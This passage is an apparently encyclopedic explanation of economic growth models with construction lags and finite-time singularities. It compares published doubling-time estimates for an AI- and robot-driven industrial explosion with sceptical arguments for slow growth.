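Suppose a larger economy is also more productive, because it does more research and gains more experience. A simple model of this is K' = aK^p, with p above 1. If p is 1.5, doubling the number of machines multiplies the new machines built each year by 2.8 instead of 2. With a = 0.8, one unit of capital at the start and no lag, the first doubling takes 8.8 months, the second 6.2 and the third 4.4. Each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into two and a half years. In general, capital that starts at one unit reaches infinity after 1/(a(p − 1)) years.

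Now suppose that new capital takes a year to start producing:

K'(t) = 0.8·K(t − 1)^1.5.

During any one year, the right side depends only on the previous year's capital, which is finite, so the capital added that year is also finite. The same argument applies to each following year, so capital never reaches infinity, however large p is. This is again the method of steps, which turns a delay equation into a sequence of ordinary differential equations, as *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2019) explains. The table starts with one unit of capital and nothing on order.

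| Year | Capital, no lag | Capital, one-year lag | Current doubling time with the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 1.8 | 19 months |
| 4 | Infinite since year 2.5 | 6.1 | 11 months |
| 6 | | 37 | 7.6 months |
| 8 | | 620 | 4.6 months |
| 10 | | 88,000 | 2.5 months |

Growth still accelerates without limit. Raising last year's capital to the power p multiplies its logarithm by p, so the logarithm of capital eventually grows by a factor of about p every lag. In the table, the logarithm grows by a factor of about 1.33 a year from year six, and this factor rises slowly towards 1.5. With ordinary exponential growth, the logarithm would increase by the same amount every year.

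### When part of the feedback has no delay

The argument fails if any part of the feedback strong enough to explode by itself acts at once. *An "adaptive" approach to control explosive aphid populations* (2023) restates a result for the equation

y'(t) = y(t)^p − y(t − τ)^q,

where growth is immediate and only the losses have a delay. If p is greater than both 1 and q, a population that starts large enough reaches infinity in finite time.

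A lag can even create a singularity if it delays something that slows growth. *Punctuated Evolution due to Delayed Carrying Capacity* (Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette, 2009) models a population whose members affect one another immediately but change the capacity of their environment only after a lag. When cooperation prevails, the population gains from it in proportion to N²/capacity, where N is the population's size. If members expand the capacity without delay, it grows along with N and the population grows exponentially. With a long enough lag, the capacity stays fixed while N² grows, and the population reaches infinity before the added capacity appears.

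Lags of varying length may not prevent a singularity either. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of investment delays, some projects finish almost at once. If output in that model rose as K^p, the rate of change of investment would be roughly proportional to K^p when growth was very fast, and capital would still reach infinity in finite time. *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) proves this kind of result for equations whose delays extend over the whole past. In one case, capital grows in proportion to (T − t)^(−(p+1)/(p−1)) as time t approaches the final date T. If p is 1.5, the exponent is −5, compared with −2 without a delay. It therefore takes a minimum lag to rule out the singularity, as it does to impose the logarithmic ceiling on growth when productivity is constant.

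### A growth explosion fed by data

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which the position of the lag matters. Production generates data, which firms use to train AI systems. With better systems, machines become more productive at tasks they already do and take over tasks from people, which increases production and generates more data.

If the amount of capital is fixed, this loop is eventually slow. People's share of tasks declines only as a power of time, so they keep some of the work for a long time. If the economy can also accumulate capital, growth becomes infinite in finite time, even if additional data brings steeply diminishing returns and capital wears out quickly.

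Two equations are enough to show the main mechanism. Let D be the stock of data, and let output be D^q·K, where q is between 0 and 1 because of diminishing returns. Each unit of output adds one unit of data, and the economy invests a share s of it:

D' = D^q·K and K' = s·D^q·K.

Capital grows s times as fast as data, so the two stocks end up nearly proportional, which makes D' proportional to D^(1+q). The exponent is above 1 for any positive q, so diminishing returns don't prevent the explosion.

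A fixed lag in either building capital or using data to raise productivity would prevent growth from reaching infinity in finite time. If new capital takes a time τ to build, past output determines how much capital will be working over the next τ years. Data can't reach infinity during that time because q is below 1. If capital instead works at once but data takes time to collect and use for training, past data determines productivity over the length of that lag, so capital grows at a finite rate.

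A construction lag, however, limits growth much more than a data lag, because it also delays reinvestment itself. If q is 0.5 and construction has a lag, the logarithm of capital eventually about doubles every lag. If only data has a lag, the economy can reinvest immediately at whatever productivity its earlier data allows. Once that productivity supports a growth rate of 50 per lag, capital multiplies by e^50 within a single lag, so the data lag removes the singularity only in a technical sense.

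### Productivity that improves with time

Technology might instead improve at a steady pace, whatever the size of the economy. Suppose the reinvestment rate rises exponentially, as a·e^(ht). Without a lag, the growth rate equals the reinvestment rate, so both the growth rate and the logarithm of capital grow exponentially.

With a fixed lag, the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the reinvestment rate, which increases by h every year. The growth rate is then roughly ht/τ, and adding it up over time gives

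log K ≈ ht²/(2τ).

Each doubling of productivity allows about one more doubling of capital per lag.

For example, suppose the reinvestment rate a starts at 0.8 per year and rises by 35% a year (h = 0.3), and the economy starts with a full pipeline. After ten years, a is 16 per year. Without a lag, capital would be doubling every 16 days and would have doubled 73 times. With a one-year lag, it would be doubling every four months and would have doubled about 18 times. The approximation gives 22 doublings and becomes more accurate later. Neither path has a singularity, but 73 doublings would produce more capital than the Earth could hold, so physical limits would end the lag-free path much sooner.

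### Lags that keep shrinking

Suppose now that the economy doubles once per cycle of construction, and that each cycle takes a fraction r of the time of the one before. If the first cycle takes τ, all the cycles together take

τ + rτ + r²τ + … = τ/(1 − r).

With a first cycle of two years and r = 0.8, infinitely many doublings fit into ten years, and the singularity returns.

Faster construction alone can't keep an economy doubling once per lag. If the reinvestment rate a stays the same while the lag τ shrinks to zero, the growth rate rises only to a. Doubling once per lag requires aτ to stay at 1.39, so the time capital takes to earn back its cost must shrink in proportion to the lag. With a two-week lag, each machine has to pay for itself in about ten days.

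The cycles must also shrink by a fixed fraction each time, rather than each year. If lags fall by 20% a year, they never reach zero, and only a finite number of cycles fits before any given date.

A minimum lag removes the singularity, but its effect appears late. If no cycle in the example can take less than two weeks, the economy grows exactly as it would without a minimum for the first 18 cycles. By then it is 260,000 times its original size, and the singularity would otherwise occur in less than ten weeks. In general, a minimum lag takes effect about τmin/(1 − r) before the singularity would have occurred, so a three-month minimum would take effect 15 months before it.

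Some lags might be hard to shorten. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers how much AI could shorten them if it removed all regulatory delays and matched the fastest construction times anyone has demonstrated. Under these assumptions, bringing a new smelter, refinery or chip plant into operation takes about a third as long as it does now, but crops grow only slightly faster. Tree growth could also matter, because Binder assumes that the economy harvests existing forests, which takes 90 days including milling. Replacing this with a one-year biological cycle changes the highest estimated growth rates by 0.15 to 0.45 per year.

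### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff (1985) described a process of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He assumed that the work of human computer scientists halved the cost of computing about every four years. Once AI systems were doing as much of this work as people, the research community would be twice as large, and costs would halve in two years. If each halving of costs doubled the community again, the halvings would take four years, then two, then one, and so on, and infinitely many would fit into eight years.

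Solomonoff's actual model is less simple because it keeps spending constant. N is the size of the research community, including AI systems, and starts at 1. The computing power that a dollar buys, x, also starts at 1. The equations are

N' = R·x and (ln x)' = 0.173·N.

In the first, a constant rate of spending, R, buys more AI researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper faster, and 0.173 is the value that gives a four-year halving time when N is 1. Combining the two gives

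N' = 0.087·(N² − 1) + R.

The N² term makes N reach infinity in a finite time for any positive R. If a year's spending at the initial price buys AI equal to the whole human community, R is 1 and Solomonoff finds that N reaches infinity in 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51, so cutting spending a hundredfold adds only about 17 years. Solving the equation exactly makes each date five to seven weeks earlier.

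Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are breaking down, and that the weakest assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially, which had so far required a series of radically new technologies. He forecast that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years, with R at 0.1.

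If AI systems start work a year after their owners pay for them, so that N'(t) = R·x(t − 1), the singularity disappears. With R at 0.1 and nothing on order at the start, the community after 11 years is about six times its original size instead of infinite. But it passes a hundred times its original size towards the end of the fourteenth year, three years later than in Solomonoff's model, so a fixed one-year lag changes the forecast fairly little.

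### What speed is worth

Lags could shrink because an economy that grows faster has more reason to shorten them. As before, a lag of τ years raises the effective cost of capital from c to c·e^(gτ). If the economy grows at 0.8 per year, getting a factory a year sooner justifies paying 2.2 times as much for it. At 0.03 per year, it justifies paying only 3% more. Getting the factory a month sooner justifies paying about 7% more at a growth rate of 0.8 per year, and 18% more at 2 per year.

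(For an investor, the rate that matters is the interest rate, which is higher than the growth rate if people consume some of the output.)

Builders today reject many ways of saving time, such as working through the night or making parts in advance in case someone needs them, because they cost too much. In an economy that doubled every year, builders would use many of these methods. Current construction times therefore partly reflect slow growth, and lags taken from today's industry are probably too long for a very fast-growing economy.

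The same discounting reduces the value of durability. The output of a machine that works for L years is worth a fraction 1 − e^(−gL) of the output of one that lasts forever. At a growth rate of 0.03, a 30-year machine is worth almost seven times as much as a three-year machine with the same yearly output. At 0.8, it is worth only 10% more. Binder notes that an economy that doubles every year grows more than a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine that lasts that long is a negligible part of the capital stock for most of its life. Fast growth therefore favours cheap equipment that wears out quickly. Forethought's podcast interview with Binder also covers this point, under the heading "cheap, disposable, infrastructure".

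To estimate how much this would help, Binder assumes firms already choose the cheapest designs at today's real interest rate of about 5%. Suppose a plant costs $100 million and a flimsier design would save $1 million. At 5%, the saving is worth $50,000 a year, so the extra wear must cost about the same, or firms would already have switched. At an interest rate of 80%, the saving is worth $800,000 a year, while the wear still costs $50,000.

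Further savings are harder because many components can't be made much lighter. For example, a building's foundations have to support its weight, and a power line's wire has to be thick enough for the current it carries. Given estimated limits for each type of capital, redesign would raise the growth rate from 0.68 to somewhat under 0.85, with about half of the gain coming from factories and other non-residential structures. These limits are judgements by the AI model Claude, not measurements, and Binder treats them as rough.

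### Faster ways to produce with known technology

Binder's other changes also use existing methods. A fully automated economy wouldn't need office buildings, business travel or driver's cabs. Every plant could be as well managed as the best ones. Robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the current wage, so producers would use more labour and less specialised machinery.

Older methods could help for the same reason. Since 1947, American industry has mostly raised output per worker by adding machinery, which increases the capital tied up in each tonne of steel. Binder calculates that the maximum growth rate of the US economy with free labour has more than halved over that period. A steel mill from 1947 with fifty workers could therefore be a better investment than a mill from 2017 with five workers and much more equipment. A computer search chose the best method from five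 years for each of 97 comparable goods. The next table assumes the shortened lags.

| Production methods | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Those of 2017, with robots and computing | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and other things only people need | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| Also with better management, shorter-lived capital and more labour | 1.28 | 6.5 months |
| Best methods since 1947, with all but the last of those changes | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 4.9 months |

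The estimates become less certain further down the table. Binder is most confident about removing offices, while the effect of much cheaper labour is an extrapolation from studies of small wage changes. The historical comparison is less reliable for machinery, which changes over time, than for goods like electricity, which hardly change. But none of these gains requires new science, and together they more than double the growth rate.

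An engineer commenting on the estimates suggests making the machines smaller, since many industrial processes run five times as fast at a fifth of the size. The engineer roughly calculates that a miniature economy would double in five weeks, and it could later build full-sized machines. Some processes, such as heating in ovens, don't scale this way, and the calculation is much cruder than Binder's.

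### How fast could a power system reproduce?

New technology could raise these rates further. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder looks for physical limits in the energy supply. If solar panels take ten days to generate the energy used to make them (their energy payback time), an economy that depends on them can't grow faster than 0.1 per day, even if nothing else uses energy.

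Today's technology is far from that. In an electrified economy running on present-day solar farms, the power sector takes about 1.6 years to generate as much electricity as it uses directly and through its suppliers. This limits the whole economy's growth to 0.48 per year before accounting for lags, compared with 1.15 if it kept using fossil fuels.

Binder then designs a power system from physical principles. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal or oil into plastic, and the best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice that minimum. Most of the possible savings therefore come from using less material. Today's solar panels need glass and frames to survive for decades outdoors. Binder's version is a plastic film that weighs 100 grams per square metre, lasts a year, and rolls out across the ground like farm sheeting.

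With iron-based batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, this system would pay back its energy in about ten days. When payback times are this short, even lags of a day or two matter. The table leaves out the factories that make the system.

| System | Energy payback | Average lag | Maximum growth, no lag (per year) | Maximum growth with lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km line and storage, current processes | 10.4 days | 2.4 days | 35 | 29 |
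| The same at the thermodynamic minimum | 3.4 days | 2.4 days | 107 | 68 |
| No line or storage, thermodynamic minimum | 0.4 days | 1.4 days | 827 | 278 |

The fixed-lag formula, W(aτ)/τ, reproduces the last column to within about 1%. The lag reduces the growth rate by a sixth in the first row and by two-thirds in the last. Much of the remaining lag comes from the day-night cycle, since a solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning.

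Factories slow growth further. In an economy that doubles about every two weeks, the average factory has been running for only about three weeks, so the energy used to build it is spread over very little output. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, needs 16 days to process as much energy as went into making it. With factories included, the doubling time of the four designs Binder considers can't be shorter than 7 to 19 days without lags, or 9 to 23 days with them. If every step in the supply chain also had 12 days of transport and waiting, the limit would still be no more than about a month.

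These are limits for one industry, and the rest of the economy might not keep up. With today's methods, making energy free would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder considers mining and smelting unlikely to slow growth much, but is less sure about robots and chips, whose supply chains are longer and harder to analyse from basic physics. The design also relies on parts that nobody has shown to last a year, such as a battery catalyst tested for only a few hundred hours. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out after a few doublings of the world's power supply, so later panels would need another source of these elements or a different design.

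Nanotechnology wouldn't necessarily escape these limits, since a nanotechnological economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a continent would still need batteries and wires. Binder can't rule out, on energy grounds alone, that one that did everything locally could double in several days.

### Three feedback loops in AI

AI development has both short and long lags, and progress in the parts with short lags could shorten the long ones. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and William MacAskill, divides AI development into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms and training methods for the next systems. In the chip technology loop, AI systems design better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories.

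| Loop | Main lag | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months, to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and produce chips | 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | 80% | 10^5 times, using energy captured on Earth |

Effective computing power counts a more efficient algorithm as additional hardware. The probabilities are the authors' rough judgements about each loop on its own, once AI has fully automated it, and they ignore obstacles such as regulation.

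The loop in which robots build more robots has the longest lag, but it is also the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, if resources allow, so any improvement in robot technology speeds up growth. The same reasoning does not apply to software, because ideas may become harder to find as fast as AI systems become better at finding them.

The authors count a loop as accelerating if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. In the equation K' = K^p, p is then above 1, which would produce a singularity if there were no lag. They cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of software output for each doubling of research input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If p is 1.2 and every improvement has to wait three months for a new model, progress is extremely fast but remains finite, with its logarithm eventually growing by about 20% every three months, or doubling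 every year.

Some software improvements, however, don't need a new model. The authors say developers could add and test some enhancements to an existing model in a day, so the minimum lag may be much shorter than three months until those enhancements run out. In practice, the room for improvement would run out before a singularity could occur. A factor of 10^12 is only 40 doublings, and Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* expects progress to level off eventually, and perhaps to slow long before it reaches physical limits.

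The authors describe three scenarios that they find fairly plausible. In the gradual one, software and chip design aren't enough to accelerate progress, so growth starts slowly because it has to wait for new chip factories, but doubling times eventually fall to months or less. In the bumpy one, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then stalls until hardware catches up. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the lags in chip design and production before the software gains run out.

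Only the rapid scenario depends on shorter lags, and the lags must shrink in time. Even if AI researchers worked out in a month how to build a chip plant in a quarter of the time, a three-year project would still take nine months, plus any time needed to make new construction equipment.

The authors also argue that the slowest parts of each loop needn't set its pace, because those parts usually contribute little and AI would shorten their lags. This is convincing for basic materials science, which chip designers can do without for a while. It is less convincing for the machines that print circuits onto chips, since a new plant can't operate without them. Like the chip plants in the economy with many industries, such a part would hold the rest back more as the other loops became faster, unless its own lag shrank too.

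## Published doubling-time estimates and the lags they assume

Published estimates of how fast a self-expanding robot economy could double range from days to two and a half years. Most start from a payback time, the time a machine takes to earn back its cost, and few model how long the machine takes to build. Every estimate implies a lag, even if it doesn't state one, so the fixed-lag formula can put them all on the same scale.

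### Payback times used as doubling times

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate an initial doubling time of about a year. In one, they calculate how long a robot takes to pay for its own construction. They start with about five months, raise this to between one and two years to account for the cost and build time of new factories, and then lower it to roughly a year to account for cheaper labour.

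Their other method estimates how long physical capital takes to make more physical capital. In 2022, US manufacturing produced value equal to a little under half of its capital, so it would need just over two years to match the full value of that capital. To double in one year, an automated economy would have to get about twice as much out of each machine, which seems achievable if robots work through nights and weekends.

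The robot method folds build time into a rough correction, and the capital method leaves it out, since the ratio of output to capital doesn't depend on how long the capital took to build. Yet neither amounts to assuming a lag of zero. With no lag, capital that pays for itself in a year doubles in 0.69 years. For the doubling time to equal the payback time P, the reinvestment rate a has to be 1/P and the growth rate g has to be ln 2/P. The formula then requires

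e^(gτ) = a/g = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44, so τ ≈ 0.53·P.

Treating a payback time as a doubling time therefore assumes an effective lag of about half the payback time. For a one-year payback, that lag is just over six months, roughly the effective lag of a factory that takes a year to build. Davidson and Hadshar's one-year figure is about right for fast but ordinary construction, though they didn't derive it that way.

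The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar estimate on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. A $50,000 robot that matches a top factory worker and never stops could produce a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of output a year, so it would pay for itself within months. Shulman treats physical replication separately from this financial return. Firms today spread the cost of a factory over about ten years of production. If the whole industrial system must double in one year, that year's output must cover the entire factory, which raises capital costs tenfold. Shulman expects savings from mass production, better technology and the end of labour costs to roughly offset this increase, and concludes that the number of robots could double in less than a year, and later in months.

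Shulman accounts for time with a tenfold penalty, which already includes some delay. On the steady path, each dollar of capital has to earn g·e^(gτ) dollars a year, while spreading its cost evenly over ten years requires only 10 cents a year. For an economy that doubles every year, the first amount is 6.9 times the second with no lag and 9.8 times with a six-month lag, so the tenfold penalty covers a lag of about six months. With a two-year lag, the ratio would be nearly 28, and Shulman's expected savings would have to be almost three times as large to offset it.

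In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman applies this reasoning to chips and solar panels. The chipmaker TSMC had about $70 billion of revenue in 2022 and about $100 billion of plant and equipment. To recover the cost of that plant and equipment from one year's sales, it would have to more than double its prices. Buyers could afford this, because a $30,000 AI chip that did work worth $100 an hour would pay for itself in 300 hours. In the sunniest places, the best solar panels take about two-thirds of a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Shulman thinks another tenfold improvement is possible, and that energy production could then double in about a month. He counts the energy needed to build the panel factories but not the time it takes to build them.

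### With and without factory construction

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, start one of their estimates from construction times, which they put at one to three years for new power plants and high-tech factories, excluding permit delays. In their toy example, an automated factory can produce another in two years, and three-quarters of the factories do so while the rest make other goods. The stock grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every 2.5 years. The example is equivalent to an economy that spreads its spending evenly over two-year builds and reinvests at 0.375 per year, which gives an effective lag of 12.5 months.

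They then consider how fast the economy would grow if factory construction did not limit it. A robot can work about five times as many hours as an employee on a 40-hour week, so a robot that replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year could earn $250,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, its annual return is about 200%, and it pays for itself in less than six months. They take this payback time as the doubling time if owners reinvest everything.

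Most of the difference between the doubling times of 2.5 years and six months comes from replacing a factory's productivity with a robot's. The shorter construction lag explains only a small part. With the factories' reinvestment rate of 0.375 and the robots' implied lag of about three months, the doubling time would be two years. With the robots' rate of 2 and the factories' 12.5-month lag, it would be ten months.

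A robot's return is a poor guide to the economy's reinvestment rate, because the $50,000 salary reflects what a worker can produce with the buildings, machines and electricity an employer already has. A second robot will earn less unless it has a second set of these. MacAskill and Moorhouse's six-month figure is therefore plausible for the first robots in existing plants, but too short for an economy that must also build more plants.

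The number of robots could grow faster with outside investment than if the robots' earnings alone paid for new ones. At a 200% return, investors would put large sums into robots until the market was saturated. Until then, growth would be limited by how fast factories can build robots.

### Robots that improve as they multiply

Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to take only days or weeks, because they assume that robots improve with cumulative production. In many industries, costs fall by a similar fraction each time cumulative production doubles. *The Industrial Explosion* concludes that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the example of solar panels, whose price fell by about 20% per doubling. At that rate, halving the cost takes about three doublings, near the middle of the one-to-five range.

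Different values in this range lead to very different timelines. Suppose the number of robots starts out doubling once a year. If the growth rate doubles each time the number of robots doubles, the first three doublings take 12, six and three months, and within two years a doubling takes less than a week. By then there are 64 times as many robots as at the start. If the growth rate doubles only after every five doublings, reaching the same speed takes almost ten years and a billion times as many robots as at the start. Natural resources could well run short before then.

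Both calculations also assume that lags shrink as fast as costs fall. If robots became 64 times as productive but the effective lag stayed at six months, the economy would double about every 50 days instead of every six days. Weekly doubling with that lag would require a reinvestment rate of more than two billion per year. Doubling that fast would therefore require both cheaper robots and new capital that starts producing within days or, at most, a few weeks of the economy paying for it.

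In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources would set. They expect atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines assemble products atom by atom, to eventually replace robot factories.

### Fruit flies as an existence proof

Living things show that such speeds are physically possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a fruit fly has a brain, a digestive system and limbs that can manipulate objects, yet a population of flies can double its biomass in less than a week in ideal conditions. Duckweed, a floating plant, takes less than two days to double. Shulman adds cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight and can double in a day.

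A fruit fly takes about ten days to grow from egg to adult, and the population doubles more than once in that time because a female lays hundreds of eggs. In the formula, flies have a moderate lag and a very high reinvestment rate. But fly larvae, like bacteria in a rich broth, start with food that other organisms made. Shulman also cautions that the equipment needed to create ideal conditions may reproduce more slowly than the organisms, and he prefers not to rest the argument on biology.

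In the 80,000 Hours interview, host Rob Wiblin objects that larger and more complex organisms tend to reproduce more slowly, and that the same might be true of a complex economy. Shulman accepts the pattern but attributes much of it to the difficulty of finding food. Within six weeks, farm chickens with unlimited feed grow far larger than wild adults. Humans also spend years learning, whereas a new robot can run a copy of an already trained AI system.

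The flies therefore show that a machine with senses and limbs can copy itself within days, but not that a whole supply chain can. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* argues that the energy needs of a self-copying, solar-powered factory may make its minimum doubling time much longer than Davidson and Hadshar think. Binder also expects energy to slow growth. At today's production costs, an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

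### Hanson's model of falling computer prices

The oldest of these estimates uses no payback times. Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, adds intelligent machines to a standard growth model in which output is

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ.

L is labour, M is computers, K is all other capital and A is the general level of technology. The exponents add up to less than 1, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Once computers are cheap enough to do people's jobs, the economy can buy labour at the price of computers, and the steady growth rate becomes

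g = (h + (α + γ)·p)/(1 − α − β − γ),

where h is the rate of general technological progress and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5, γ at 0.02 and h at 1% a year, and assumes that computer prices halve every two years. Growth is then 45% a year and output doubles every 18 months, compared with 16 years before the machines take over.

The result is very sensitive to the exponents, because the denominator is small. Raising every exponent by 20% shrinks the denominator from 0.23 to 0.08 and cuts the doubling time to less than six months. If people keep jobs that account for an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months.

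Hanson states that new capital is available instantly and never wears out, so the lag in this model is zero. Adding a lag wouldn't change the steady growth rate, but it would lower output. If every machine arrived a year after its purchase, the capital stock on the steady path would be smaller by a constant factor. With a fixed saving share, this one-year lag would delay each level of output by about four years, because lower output means less investment in capital, which lowers output again.

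A lag slows growth in an AK economy, where growth comes from reinvestment, but not in Hanson's model, where it comes from technology that improves regardless of investment. *The AI Industrial Explosion* lists Hanson's paper among the estimates that agree with a doubling time of about a year, but the agreement is partly a coincidence because Hanson's result depends on how fast computer prices fall. If they halved every year, his economy would double in under ten months, and if they halved every four years, it would take almost three years.

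### Why robot sales are a poor guide

In an April 2026 report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months since 2022. Output of four-legged robots was about 81,000 and was doubling every ten months. Output of robotic arms, a mature product, was about 570,000 in 2025 and takes eight years to double.

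They warn that the humanoid trend starts from a tiny base and is probably anomalous, since growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million. Also, most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work.

This makes humanoids a good example of growth that is not self-financed. A robot used in a laboratory or an advertisement earns almost nothing towards the cost of the next one. If robot earnings were the only source of funding, the reinvestment rate would be close to zero and the number of humanoids would hardly grow. Sales can still double every six months because the rest of the economy pays for the robots and supplies their motors, chips and factories.

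Outside money can support many more doublings, but not indefinitely. At $30,000 each, 16,000 robots cost about $500 million. After 12 more doublings, manufacturers would be making 66 million robots a year for $2 trillion, less than 2% of world output. After 17, they would be making two billion a year, at a cost of about half of current world output. Somewhere between 12 and 17 doublings, the robots' own output would have to start funding most of the growth, and the lag would then slow every doubling.

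The same caution applies to the wartime examples that Denain and Rivière collect. During the Second World War, annual growth in US fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, and synthetic rubber output grew 4.65-fold a year from almost nothing. Governments achieved this expansion by diverting resources from other uses, so these cases show how quickly one industry can grow inside a much larger economy.

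Denain and Rivière don't estimate a doubling time for a self-expanding economy. They mostly set aside robots building robots because they think it would matter only after many capable robots were in use, but their build times are still useful for choosing a lag. If owners spread their spending evenly over construction, the effective lag is half the build time. That is three to four and a half months for the fastest Chinese projects, which take six to nine months, and a year or more in most Western countries, where projects take two years or more. Converting an old plant can also save time, as when Ford switched a factory in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

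### The estimates on one scale

The next table lists the estimates in order of reinvestment rate, with all doubling times in months. The values of a and τ, and the doubling times in the last two columns, are this reference's own calculations. They use the fixed-lag formula and ignore wear. For estimates based on payback, τ is the lag that makes the doubling time equal to the payback time. For Hanson, a is the published growth rate, treated as if it came from reinvestment.

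| Estimate | Treatment of lag | Published doubling time | Implied a (per year) | Implied τ | Doubling time if τ = 3 months | Doubling time if τ = 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, factories | Modelled | 30 | 0.38 | 12.5 months | 24 | 35 |
| Hanson, main case | Left out | 18 | 0.45 | None | 20 | 31 |
| Binder, emergency plant use | Modelled | 14 | 0.70 | 3.5 months | 14 | 24 |
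| Davidson and Hadshar, initial, and Shulman's one-year case | Folded into costs or left out | 12 | 1 | 6 months | 10 | 20 |
| Hanson, higher exponents | Left out | 5.5 | 1.5 | None | 7 | 16 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, robots | Left out | 6 | 2 | 3 months | 6 | 14 |
| Shulman, improved solar power | Left out | 1 | 12 | 16 days | 2 | 7 |
| Davidson and Hadshar, weekly doubling | Left out | 0.2 | 52 | 4 days | 1.1 | 5 |

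In the first four rows, lengthening the lag from three months to two years adds nine to eleven months to the doubling time. A two-year effective lag is pessimistic, since it corresponds to factories that take about four years to build. Even with that lag, all four economies would double within three years.

The fastest estimates depend much more on the lag than the slower ones do. A two-year lag lengthens a one-week doubling time to five months, about twenty times as long. The longest doubling time in the table is about 130 times the shortest, but if every economy had a two-year lag, it would be only seven times the shortest. Forecasts of doubling in weeks therefore need evidence of very short lags, which none of these sources provides for a whole economy. Forecasts of doubling in about a year depend mainly on the reinvestment rate.

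### The case for much slower growth

Some economists and AI researchers expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. The economist Charles Jones argues that production is like a chain, only as strong as its weakest link. For example, computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

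History partly supports this argument. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, engines, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, adds that AI can't create land or natural resources and that organisations and politics change slowly. Growth did not speed up even though a desktop computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s.

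Jones calculates that if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which is half of the economy's inputs, output would rise by only 19%. A standard formula gives this result if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.2 and the supply of everything else stays fixed, since 2^(1/4) is about 1.19. On the same assumptions, automating 95% of inputs would multiply output by only 2.1.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a full model around this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model, total production stays finite even when the output of some tasks is infinite. A summary of their webinar by Markus' Academy, a Princeton series, describes the result as possible explosive growth "with a 75-year delay". In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, a rate that doubles output in less than six years.

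In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor (2026) expects automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to consider, and mainly for that reason expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

Binder expects that automating 95% of tasks could increase production twentyfold, not 2.1-fold, because freed workers can move to the remaining tasks. The formula behind the 19% figure keeps the supply of the remaining inputs fixed. Which number is closer to the truth depends on how easily workers and machines can move to the tasks that limit production. Moving a clerk to a warehouse is much easier than finding more land or another maker of chip-printing machines.

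For decades, each doubling of the amount of computing raised the industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling. Shulman attributes this to computers being able to do only a few kinds of task, and expects the fraction to rise to one or more as machines become able to do most jobs. This is reasonable for machines that can replace people broadly, but no such machines have existed, so the historical record can't confirm it.

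The weak-links argument concerns how productive capital is while people still do essential work, and how long that period lasts. The doubling-time estimates mostly describe growth after that period. A 75-year wait for near-complete automation would delay the start of fast growth but would not lengthen the doublings that follow.

Build times alone would have to be very long to produce the slow growth that Jones and Tonetti find. In an economy with a reinvestment rate of 1 per year, holding growth to 13% would take an effective lag of 17 years. With a two-year lag, the reinvestment rate would have to be as low as 0.16 per year to give the same growth. Sceptics therefore have a much stronger case for slow growth if they argue that capital will be unproductive or automation will come late than if they argue that factories are slow to build.

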